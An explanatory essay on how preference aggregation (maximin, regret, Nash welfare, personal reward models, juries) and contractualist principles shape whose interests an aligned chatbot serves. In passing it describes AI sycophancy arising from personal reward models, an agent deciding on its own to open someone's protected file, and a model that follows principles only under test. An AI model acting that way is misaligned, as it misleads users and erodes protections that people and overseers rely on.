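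Suppose the company behind the admissions chatbot divides its 100 raters by age into two groups of 50, each including 10 of the 20 low-income students. Both groups prefer answers without the grant by 40 to 10. Both reward models score those answers higher, so maximin training leaves the grant out, and every group appears to agree. If the company divided raters by income instead, the low-income students would have their own reward model.

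Inferring groups from raters' choices avoids relying on the wrong demographic category, but the groups depend on which disagreements are common in the data. If the company asks for two groups and most comparisons concern length, the algorithm will probably separate people who like long answers from people who like short ones. The students will again be a minority in both groups.

Maximin ignores group size, so it can protect the five people whom a joke demeans against 1,000 who enjoy it. It would give the same power to five people who want the chatbot to demean others. Whoever defines the groups decides whose low score can override everyone else's, and an algorithm can't make that decision without somebody's judgment about which groups matter.

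### Where each group's zero lies

Even if raters are grouped correctly, their comparisons can't be used to identify the worst-off group, because comparisons don't determine the zero point of each group's reward scale. Shirali and colleagues rule out maximin for this reason.

In the financial-aid example, suppose the company treats low-income students and other users as two groups and sets the value of leaving the grant out at zero for both:

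| | Low-income students | Other users | Worst result | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the grant out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Mention the grant | 10 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

A person's loss is the difference between her favourite response and the one she gets. Maximin leaves the grant out because a worst result of 0 is better than −1. Minimising the largest individual loss includes it, because a loss of 1 is smaller than a loss of 10.

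If mentioning the grant counts as zero instead, leaving it out scores −10 for the students, and maximin gives the opposite result. The losses are still 10 and 1, because each is the difference between two of the same person's scores. Decision theorists call this kind of loss regret. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) trains with a single reward and uses the same property, that adding a constant to the reward doesn't change regret. Methods that maximise reward, by contrast, often need a fixed reference point, such as a score of zero for the answer "I don't know".

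Developers usually deal with the problem by normalising the scores. *MPO* calls this particularly crucial for maximin, and it recalibrates each reward function against the starting model. This may look like a technical detail, but it can settle the outcome. The table below shows what maximin recommends in the financial-aid example if the chatbot may vary its answers at random and there is no penalty for drifting:

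| What counts as zero for each group | How often the chatbot mentions the grant |
|---|---|
| Leaving the grant out | Never |
| The group's least favourite response | 9% of the time |
| The starting model's average | As often as the starting model did |
| The group's favourite response | 91% of the time |
| Mentioning the grant | Always |

The preferences are the same in every row. When the starting model's average counts as zero, any change puts one of the groups below zero, so each group can veto every change to the starting model, which neither group chose. When each group's favourite counts as zero, a group's score is the negative of its loss, so maximin minimises the largest loss.

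Minimising the largest loss is closer to Nagel's rule than maximin on reward scores is. Nagel's rule looks for the result that is least unacceptable to the person who finds it most unacceptable, and a student who would miss out on money for college has a much stronger objection than users who would have to read an irrelevant line. But the match isn't exact, because Nagel gave priority to the worst-off person, and the size of a loss doesn't show how badly off someone is. If a wealthy user stood to lose 10 and a poor one 1, minimising the largest loss would favour the wealthy user.

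Maximin would give the same result as Nagel's view if the scores measured how well people's lives were going. Suppose the students' lives are at level 20 if the chatbot leaves out the grant and 30 if it mentions it, while the other users' lives are at 80 and 79 respectively. The lowest level is higher when the chatbot mentions the grant, so maximin requires mentioning it. But a developer can't get the 20 and the 80 from comparisons between answers.

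Minimising the largest loss still requires scores with a common unit, though not a common zero. If the students' scores were 20 times smaller, their largest loss would be 0.5, and the chatbot would leave the grant out. Students who click carelessly would get similarly small scores.

The rule's choice can also depend on responses that the chatbot never gives. Suppose a third response is worth 15 to the other users and −20 to the students. The other users now lose 15 if the chatbot leaves the grant out and 16 if it mentions it, while the students would lose 30 under the third response. Leaving the grant out has the smallest maximum loss, 15, so the students miss the information because the other users preferred a response that the chatbot doesn't give.

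*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) considers another option, Nash welfare, which multiplies people's scores instead of adding them or taking the lowest. Doubling one person's scores doubles the product for every policy, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Adding a constant to one person's scores can still change the ranking, but a version based on John Nash's theory of bargaining prevents this by subtracting each person's lowest score before multiplying.

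For the 100 raters, this version chooses the probability q of mentioning the grant that maximizes (10q)²⁰ × (1 − q)⁸⁰. That probability is 20%, the same as sampling in proportion gave. It would still be 20% if the grant were worth 1,000 to each student instead of 10, because that change only multiplies the whole expression by a constant. This rule needs neither a common zero nor a common unit, but in this case its result doesn't depend on how much anyone has at stake.

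### A reward model for each person

A developer can reduce pooling within groups by making them smaller. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) analyse the trade-off in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*. A reward model for a smaller group matches its members better, but it learns from fewer comparisons and so makes larger random errors. With groups of one, every rater would have her own reward model, but almost nobody makes enough comparisons to train one from scratch.

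One approach gives each person's reward model a common part and a personal part. The common part turns each response into a short list of feature values and is trained on everyone's comparisons. The personal part is a list of weights, one for each feature. If a response has 2 for brevity and −1 for warmth, a person with weights of 3 and 1 scores it 3 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 5. Someone with weights of −1 and 2 scores it −4.

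This greatly reduces the number of weights the developer has to learn. Suppose a language model describes each response with 1,000 numbers and there are 1,000 raters. Separate linear reward models would need a million weights in total. If the common part condenses the 1,000 numbers to 10 features, it has 10,000 weights, and the raters' own weights add another 10,000. The developer can then add a new user by learning 10 weights. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) cites earlier work in which ten comparisons were enough to infer a user's weights.

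Park and colleagues prove their guarantees on the assumption that raters differ substantially along every common feature. If only five raters in 1,000 care about something, it may never become a feature, and no set of personal weights can express it. For example, a student's reward model can't favour answers about financial aid unless the common features distinguish them from other answers. So the method still pools raters when it learns the common features.

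If personal models work, users no longer conflict over private answers, as with the three groups who wanted summaries of different lengths, so there is no loss to compensate or justify. But the company has to know enough about each user. A student who has just opened an account hasn't compared any answers, and if the company uses the average user's weights for her, the chatbot will leave out the grant. Ten comparisons about tone and length wouldn't reveal that she needs it either. This may partly explain why personalisation made so little difference in PRISM-X.

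### Combining personal models when the answer is shared

A city's plaque or a forum's decision to remove a post has to be the same for everyone, so someone must combine the personal scores. Park and colleagues propose a family of rules for N people with scores r₁ to r_N:

(1/α) × log((exp(αr₁) + … + exp(αr_N)) / N)

As α approaches zero, the result approaches the average score. Large negative values bring it close to the lowest score, and large positive values to the highest. Suppose one response has scores of 0 and 4 from two people, and another has 1.5 from both. The first has the higher average, at 2 compared with 1.5. With α at −1, the first response gets about 0.7 and the second still gets 1.5.

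This formula doesn't solve the zero-point problem, because adding 10 to one person's scores can change the ranking, even though adding the same number to everyone's scores doesn't. Comparisons also can't determine α, which sets how much priority low scores get. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* separates the statistical task of learning preferences from the moral choice of how to combine them, and a survey, *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), observes that results depend strongly on that choice. With personal reward models, the developer at least has to make the choice openly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* regards this as an advantage of such methods, but warns that some of the work is still in preprints and isn't settled practice.

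Jury learning chooses by having models of individual raters vote. Freedman builds this into a pipeline that changes over time. A language model proposes several responses, each juror's personal reward model ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. When values change, the developer recruits new raters, learns only their personal weights, and adds them to the pool of jurors.

Freedman tested the idea on simulated raters from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. She gave them weights on six moral concerns, such as care, equality and respect for authority, and estimated each rater's weights from 20 comparisons. The estimated models ranked between 86% and 91% of response pairs correctly. Juries of 30 then voted on questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft under four voting rules.

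When all the jurors came from one century, the four rules usually picked the same response in seven of nine cases. With jurors from all three centuries, the rules agreed on only one of three questions. On gender equality, two rules most often chose the response that the 16th-century juries favoured, and the other two most often chose the 20th-century juries' favourite. The test shows that a developer can change the result by counting the votes differently, even if every juror's ranking stays the same. It can't show how often the choice of rule matters in practice, because the jurors were artificial and there were only three questions.

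A jury does well on the fungibility reading, because anyone can check which jurors lost and how they ranked the alternatives. It does less well on justifiability. Freedman notes that multiplying a juror's weights by any positive number leaves her ballot unchanged, so a student with much at stake has the same vote as a user who is mildly bored. If six of the 30 jurors are low-income students, a majority vote still goes against them by 24 to 6. The company could give them more seats when the question is about paying for college, but then the choice of jurors would largely decide the result before the vote. The jury also can't choose an answer about the grant if the language model didn't generate one.

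Shared answers also give raters a reason to exaggerate. Someone who misreports her tastes to a private chatbot only makes her own answers worse, but when the answer is shared, she can exaggerate to move it closer to what she wants. Park and colleagues design a system of charges, borrowed from auction theory, that makes honest reporting each rater's best option. It treats a rater's utility as her satisfaction with the result minus what she pays. That assumes a dollar is worth the same to everyone, but a charge that a wealthy rater hardly notices could keep away the low-income students whose judgments the company needs.

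### What personal answers cost

A company that mentions the grant only to those who need it has to know or guess who is poor. Personal weights can themselves be revealing, since a list of how much someone cares about equality, loyalty and authority summarizes her moral outlook. Federated training keeps the developer from seeing a group's raw comparisons, but the chatbot still needs information about the user when it answers her. If everyone's answer included a sentence about financial aid, it would reach the students who need it without the company needing any of this information.

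Personal models may also encourage flattery. If a user tends to prefer answers that agree with her, her model gives agreement more weight and the chatbot agrees with her more often. Her next comparisons are then between answers that all agree with her to some degree, and she may never see the answer that would have changed her mind. A pooled model would partly offset this tendency with the judgments of people who hold other views, which a purely personal model doesn't use. Keeping facts the same for everyone, as Gârbacea proposes, would limit the damage, but users who value being agreed with might rate the result lower.

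Personal models can also make harm to third parties worse. Freedman allows negative weights, so a person can dislike a quality others value, and her simulated 16th-century traditionalists have an average weight of −1 on equality. A personal reward model for one of these traditionalists would score a demeaning answer higher because it was demeaning. A jury might at least include some of the people the answer demeans. If the answer is private, those people depend on a rule that overrides the traditionalist's preferences, and the company must be able to defend that rule to him as well as to them.

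## Principles that can be justified to each person

A rule against demeaning answers has to hold even for a user whose own reward model scores such answers highly, so the rule can't be based on that user's comparisons. Some philosophers and computer scientists argue that developers should base alignment in general (the work of making AI systems behave as they should) on principles they could defend to everyone a system affects, and use raters' comparisons only to teach the system how those principles apply.

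### Fair principles under disagreement

Gabriel, who works at Google DeepMind, set out an influential version of this view in 2020. People hold reasonable but conflicting moral views. Even a company that had found the true moral theory couldn't convince everyone else of it, so building it into widely used systems would impose some people's values on the rest. Gabriel concluded that developers should look for a fair way to choose principles rather than try to find the correct moral theory. People can accept the same principle for different reasons. One user may oppose humiliating strangers because she thinks every life is sacred, and another because he wouldn't want to be humiliated himself.

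Gabriel considered several ways to find such principles. Developers could start from ideas that many traditions already accept, such as human rights, though people who all endorse "fairness" may mean different things by it. They could ask what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance. Or they could let people discuss the principles and vote, though this brings back the problems of counting votes.

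He and Geoff Keeling develop the argument in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025). They think two popular goals for AI (following human intentions, and being helpful, honest and harmless) give too little guidance to systems that work in many settings and affect several parties. They also think neither goal gives enough weight to the need to justify a system's behaviour to the people it affects. The admissions chatbot, for example, could do what most of its customers intend, and be honest and helpful to them, without ever mentioning the Pell Grant.

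Gabriel and Keeling propose that AI systems should follow principles that result from fair processes, and they describe this as the fair treatment of claims. Since people have claims whether or not they rate anything, treating claims fairly isn't the same as giving every comparison equal weight. But "fair" still has to be defined. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, the talk that recommended lotteries, starts from Gabriel's view and addresses what fairness requires when people disagree about values and have claims of different strengths. A lottery, a vote and a rule that the strongest claim wins would give the student very different chances.

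### Standards for each role, and a veto

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that affected people negotiate separate standards for each role an AI system fills. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and an assistant should meet an ideal of good assistance. They suggest that a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what the user wants, leaves hard personal choices to her, and refuses to harm other people on her behalf. Raters would still compare answers, but only to show the system what the standard means in practice.

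The veto proposed for copyright holders in the example of copyrighted stories could rest on Scanlon's contractualism, or on the prediction that everyone would prefer the policy once they understood its benefits and drawbacks. If users understand the policy perfectly and still want the stories, only the contractualist justification protects the copyright holders.

A veto works well for copyright because the law already determines who owns what. The student has no comparable right to hear about financial aid, so a company that honoured only established rights would not give her a veto. Nozick's version of the compensation reading also depended on prior entitlements.

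Vetoes can also rule out every option. If the student vetoed any answer that omits the grant and a user who hates clutter vetoed any answer that includes it, the chatbot couldn't answer at all. Scanlon's test avoids this because it compares the objections, and the student's is much stronger. A developer could turn the result into a rule that works like a veto in similar cases.

This reply requires comparing what different people stand to lose, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard as a serious difficulty for utilitarians. If one person's refusal to wear a mask would make another severely ill, they still give the illness more weight than the inconvenience, but they hold that each such comparison needs a moral justification. A contractualist therefore only has to rank the competing objections in a particular dispute, while a utilitarian has to put every gain and loss on one scale.

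Sometimes negotiators won't agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that developers could use standards that people would hypothetically accept, and that each party can run its own system where it hardly affects outsiders. For systems that impose serious burdens on others, where a guarantee would matter most, they offer little more than the hope that people will at least negotiate minimal safety standards. They are more convincing when they point out that adding up preferences also requires agreement, on the harder question of how to weigh everybody's preferences against each other.

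### Approximating agreement cheaply

Even a small negotiation takes time, and nobody can assemble everyone a chatbot affects. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems estimate what people would agree to, and put more effort into this when the stakes are higher. The idea comes from research on how humans make moral decisions with limited time and information.

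The agreement they have in mind leaves each person better off than she would be without it. One way to choose the best such agreement is to pick the one with the highest Nash product, a form of Nash welfare that multiplies together each person's gain over what she would have had with no deal. Suppose one arrangement gives two people gains of 10 and 1, and another gives them 4 each. The first has the higher total, 11 against 8, but the second has the higher product, 16 against 10. If anyone gains nothing, the product is zero.

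Having people negotiate an agreement, as members of a citizens' assembly do, takes the most resources. An AI system could instead simulate the negotiation, using what it knows about each person. Applying a stored result, such as a rule, takes the fewest resources. Suppose a town bans noise after 10 pm, but everyone within earshot of a New Year's party has agreed to the party. A police officer who knows only the rule will stop it, while an AI system that knew the neighbours had agreed could justify an exception.

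Levine and colleagues suggest that the system choose whichever method m has the highest expected value of

(Nash product of the arrangement that m finds) − (cost of using m)

The formula reflects the idea that careful thought is worth its cost only when it is likely to improve the result, but its answer depends on the unit. With two people, measuring everything in cents instead of dollars multiplies the product by 10,000 and the cost by only 100, so expensive methods would count as worthwhile far more often.

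The methods that use fewer resources also bring back pooling. Levine and colleagues describe RLHF as a way of applying stored precedents, and they consider equal weights on everyone's welfare a reasonable default when negotiation would take too many resources. A pooled reward model could then count as a rough estimate of what people would agree to. This is plausible for a chatbot's tone, where nobody has much to lose, but much less plausible for the grant, because pooled scores do not indicate that the stakes are high enough to call for a better method.

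To test the trade-off, the researchers wrote 240 cases that an AI agent might face. In the 120 hard ones, following a common rule prevented an outcome that would benefit everyone, including the person the rule protected. In one kind of case, an agent had to decide whether to open a protected file belonging to a research collaborator it couldn't reach. The researchers gave four language models different instructions for the same cases. Models told to rely on rules did well on the easy cases and badly on the hard ones. Models that simulated a negotiation were almost always right but wrote the longest responses. Models that first chose between the two methods were in between on both accuracy and length.

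But "right" here means matching the answer the researchers had chosen. They had worked out those answers by asking what the parties would agree to, so it isn't surprising that models did best when told to reason the same way. The experiment shows that instructions can steer a model towards this kind of reasoning, but not that the owner of the file would have consented, because the owners were fictional.

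Mutual benefit also differs from Scanlon's standard, as the Transmitter Room shows. Interrupting the match makes each viewer slightly worse off, so Jones has nothing to offer them unless he can pay. If he can't, a bargain for mutual benefit leaves him in pain. Levine and colleagues say that much of their proposal would work with other standards, including Scanlon's. In a separate comment, *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin recommend a version centred on impartial deliberation. That version would help Jones if it meant considering how bad his hour would be, rather than what he could trade for relief.

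### What people consider a fair compromise

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested whether ordinary people find the Nash product more appealing than a utilitarian sum. For a proposal c, let u be what a group gains and b the group's share of the population. The two rules choose the proposal with the highest value of

- sum: b₁u₁(c) + b₂u₂(c) + b₃u₃(c)
- product: u₁(c)^b₁ × u₂(c)^b₂ × u₃(c)^b₃

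In one scenario, three equally large groups would save different amounts on the average medical visit. Because the groups are the same size, we can leave out the shares without changing either ranking:

| | First group | Second group | Third group | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal one | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Proposal two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Proposal three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

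The sum favours proposal two, which does almost nothing for the first group, and the product favours proposal three.

The researchers recruited adults in the United States through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The participants imagined advising a local health department and picked the "best compromise" among three proposals affecting costs, travel times, waiting times or years of life. Some saw only the numbers. Others also saw a chart whose areas represented the sums, a chart whose volumes represented the products, or both.

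When the rules disagreed, participants who saw only numbers chose the product's proposal in 54% of answers and the sum's in 17%. With charts, the product's share rose to between 67% and 76%, and participants did not come to favour the sum even when the chart was designed around it. The product was also more popular than maximin and than a sum with a penalty for inequality. The answers from participants without charts are less reliable, because when both rules favoured the same proposal, only 42% of those answers picked it, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

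Moore and colleagues gave language models the same problems, with written descriptions of the two calculations instead of the charts. A 2023 version of GPT-4 preferred the product over the sum even more strongly than people did. But in the simpler scenarios, it often failed to choose the answer that both rules supported, and smaller models' answers were closer to random. These models are too old for the results to be strong evidence about current ones.

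A utilitarian can explain the human results without giving up utilitarianism. Moore and colleagues point out that choosing the highest product is equivalent to choosing the highest sum of logarithms. The first $50 off a medical bill probably helps people more than the next $50 does. If well-being rises with the logarithm of the savings, proposal three produces a total of 11.8 and proposal two produces 9.2. Participants may have been adding up well-being rather than the dollars that the researchers added up.

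Every proposal in the scenarios also gave every group some benefit, so participants never had to say whether a large gain for many people could justify a serious loss for one, which is the case that matters most to the separateness objection. Asking for a "compromise" may have encouraged them to spread the benefits.

Even a cleaner experiment couldn't settle which rule is right. Surveys are useful for finding out whether other people share the intuitions philosophers rely on about cases like the Transmitter Room. But the participants had no stake in the proposals. Someone who loses under the product can ask why strangers' approval should give her a reason to accept it, just as the outvoted student could ask about the majority's preferences.

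### Where the counting comes back

Collective Constitutional AI (Huang et al., 2024) was an attempt to gather principles from the public and train a language model on them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard it as a step towards aligning systems with shared principles instead of preferences. Asking people for principles has a clear advantage over asking them to compare answers. A wealthy user who finds the grant irrelevant to her own question may still agree that a college adviser should tell families about aid they could receive.

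But the public can propose more principles than a company can use, and some will conflict, so the company has to choose among them. Suppose 80 wealthy people and 20 low-income people vote on two principles for the admissions chatbot. Under the first, the chatbot leaves out anything most users don't need, and 95% of the wealthy voters and 10% of the low-income voters support it. Under the second, the chatbot mentions financial aid, and 70% of each group supports it. A simple count ranks brevity first, by 78% to 70%. Multiplying the two groups' rates of support ranks financial aid first, by 0.49 to 0.095, because a principle then needs support from both groups. The company could use that method, but only if it had already divided the voters by income rather than age.

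Developers also return to counting when they apply the principles. As Levine and colleagues explain, constitutional AI first has the model criticise and revise its own answers in light of the written principles, then trains it on the revised answers. But the developer then fits a reward model to AI feedback on new answers, which again gives each answer a single score.

Principles often leave the decision to whoever applies them. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, cites findings that the principles conflict or don't favour one answer in a substantial share of preference data. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares annotators who resolve such conflicts to judges, and argues that current methods give them too much discretion with too little scrutiny. It warns of "alignment-washing", in which written principles create a false impression of ethical compliance.

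This can undo a fair choice of principles. Suppose the admissions chatbot's constitution has five principles that bear on the answer about the grant. One favours telling low-income families about aid, and four favour brevity or relevance. If the judging model applies one of the five at random each time, the grant answer wins 20% of comparisons and scores −1.39 relative to the other answer. It got the same score when 80 of 100 perfectly consistent raters preferred to leave the grant out, but the company is now counting principles instead of people.

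The company could prevent this by ranking the principles and applying the one about aid first. It would also need to check what the chatbot actually writes, because a student can't rely on a principle that the chatbot follows only in a test. Razeghi points out that a test on a fixed collection of answers can miss failures if the deployed model tends to produce different answers.

In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that on questions where people reasonably disagree, crowdsourcing, RLHF and constitutional AI neither provide good enough evidence for a model's answers nor make those answers politically legitimate. This is a strong reason not to treat a public vote on principles as final. But a company still has to decide how its model responds when a user asks about euthanasia, and somebody may also object if the model declines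 to answer.

### Whose agreement counts

Most people affected by an AI system will never negotiate its principles, so contractualists have to ask what those people would accept. Critics can object that a hypothetical agreement only expresses the views of whoever constructs it. Levine and colleagues chose the correct answers for their cases, and a developer who simulates a negotiation also chooses what the imagined parties know and want. The owner of the protected file, for example, might care more about her privacy than about the benefit of having an agent open it.

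A contractualist can reply that imagining agreement is a way to look for reasons people could accept, and isn't meant to bind them as a signed contract does. A developer can check the result by asking some of them. Levine and colleagues suggest having AI systems argue on behalf of different parties and letting a human committee accept or reject the outcome. That makes the method less dependent on one person's imagination, but only if the committee includes people the outcome would disadvantage. These checks also help less when an agent has to act before anyone can review its guess about what people would accept. A rule against opening other people's files gives a file's owner protection she can count on, and an agent weakens that protection if it decides for itself when she would waive the rule.

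Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, agree with Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that adding up preferences is a mistake, but argue that people with harmful values who negotiate may simply endorse what they already believe. They observe that where corruption is common, people often see bribery as an ordinary way to get things done. Officials and the businesses that pay them might agree that an assistant should help arrange bribes. Kazeev and Phan would therefore set requirements that no agreement can override. The system should aim to be competent, within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness.

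Somebody who can't afford the bribe could reject the officials' agreement, so leaving her out made the procedure unfair. But including her isn't enough if the others don't think she deserves equal standing. A contractualist then has to say that their objections to helping her are unreasonable, whatever they believe. Kazeev and Phan are right that the procedure can't supply this moral commitment.

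Kazeev and Phan also have to justify their floor. They defend it as what people want from AI on reflection, rather than what they reward in the moment, which is a claim about hypothetical agreement. The floor also covers only some of the claims at issue. A competent adviser would probably mention the grant, but a demeaning joke can be lawful and contain no factual error. Kazeev and Phan allow for further safety limits on lawful but harmful answers, but setting those limits raises the same questions about whose objections count.

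### The approach under the four readings

People who negotiate for themselves remain separate people, so an actual agreement doesn't depend on the conflation that Rawls criticised. A simulated agreement might, because a single system imagines itself in each person's position and then decides for all of them, much like the impartial spectator. Levine and colleagues mention the impartial spectator as another method an AI system could use, and their simplest version of simulated bargaining even maximises the parties' total benefit. A simulation keeps people separate only if each imagined person can refuse the agreement.

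An agreement for mutual benefit leaves nobody worse off than she would have been without it, but whether that answers the compensation reading depends on where the comparison starts. A student who had no college adviser before gains something from a chatbot that never mentions the grant, so she counts as a beneficiary while missing the information she needs most. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that people can also agree to compensate someone for a harm, which would at least give something back to those who lose.

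On the fungibility reading, written principles help because a company can record whose claim each one protects and why, and anyone can later check whether the system honoured it. Fitting one score to judgments made under all the principles erases the connection to the people whose claims the principles protect, just as fitting one score to all raters' judgments erases the connection to individual raters.

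The approach does best on justifiability. By comparing what individuals stand to lose, the company can justify the line about financial aid to a user who is wealthy, and the refusal of a demeaning joke to the user who wanted it. Neither justification appeals to a total, so neither would change if more users complained. But the company can give the first justification only if someone has thought of financial aid, and a panel without low-income students may never propose a principle about it.
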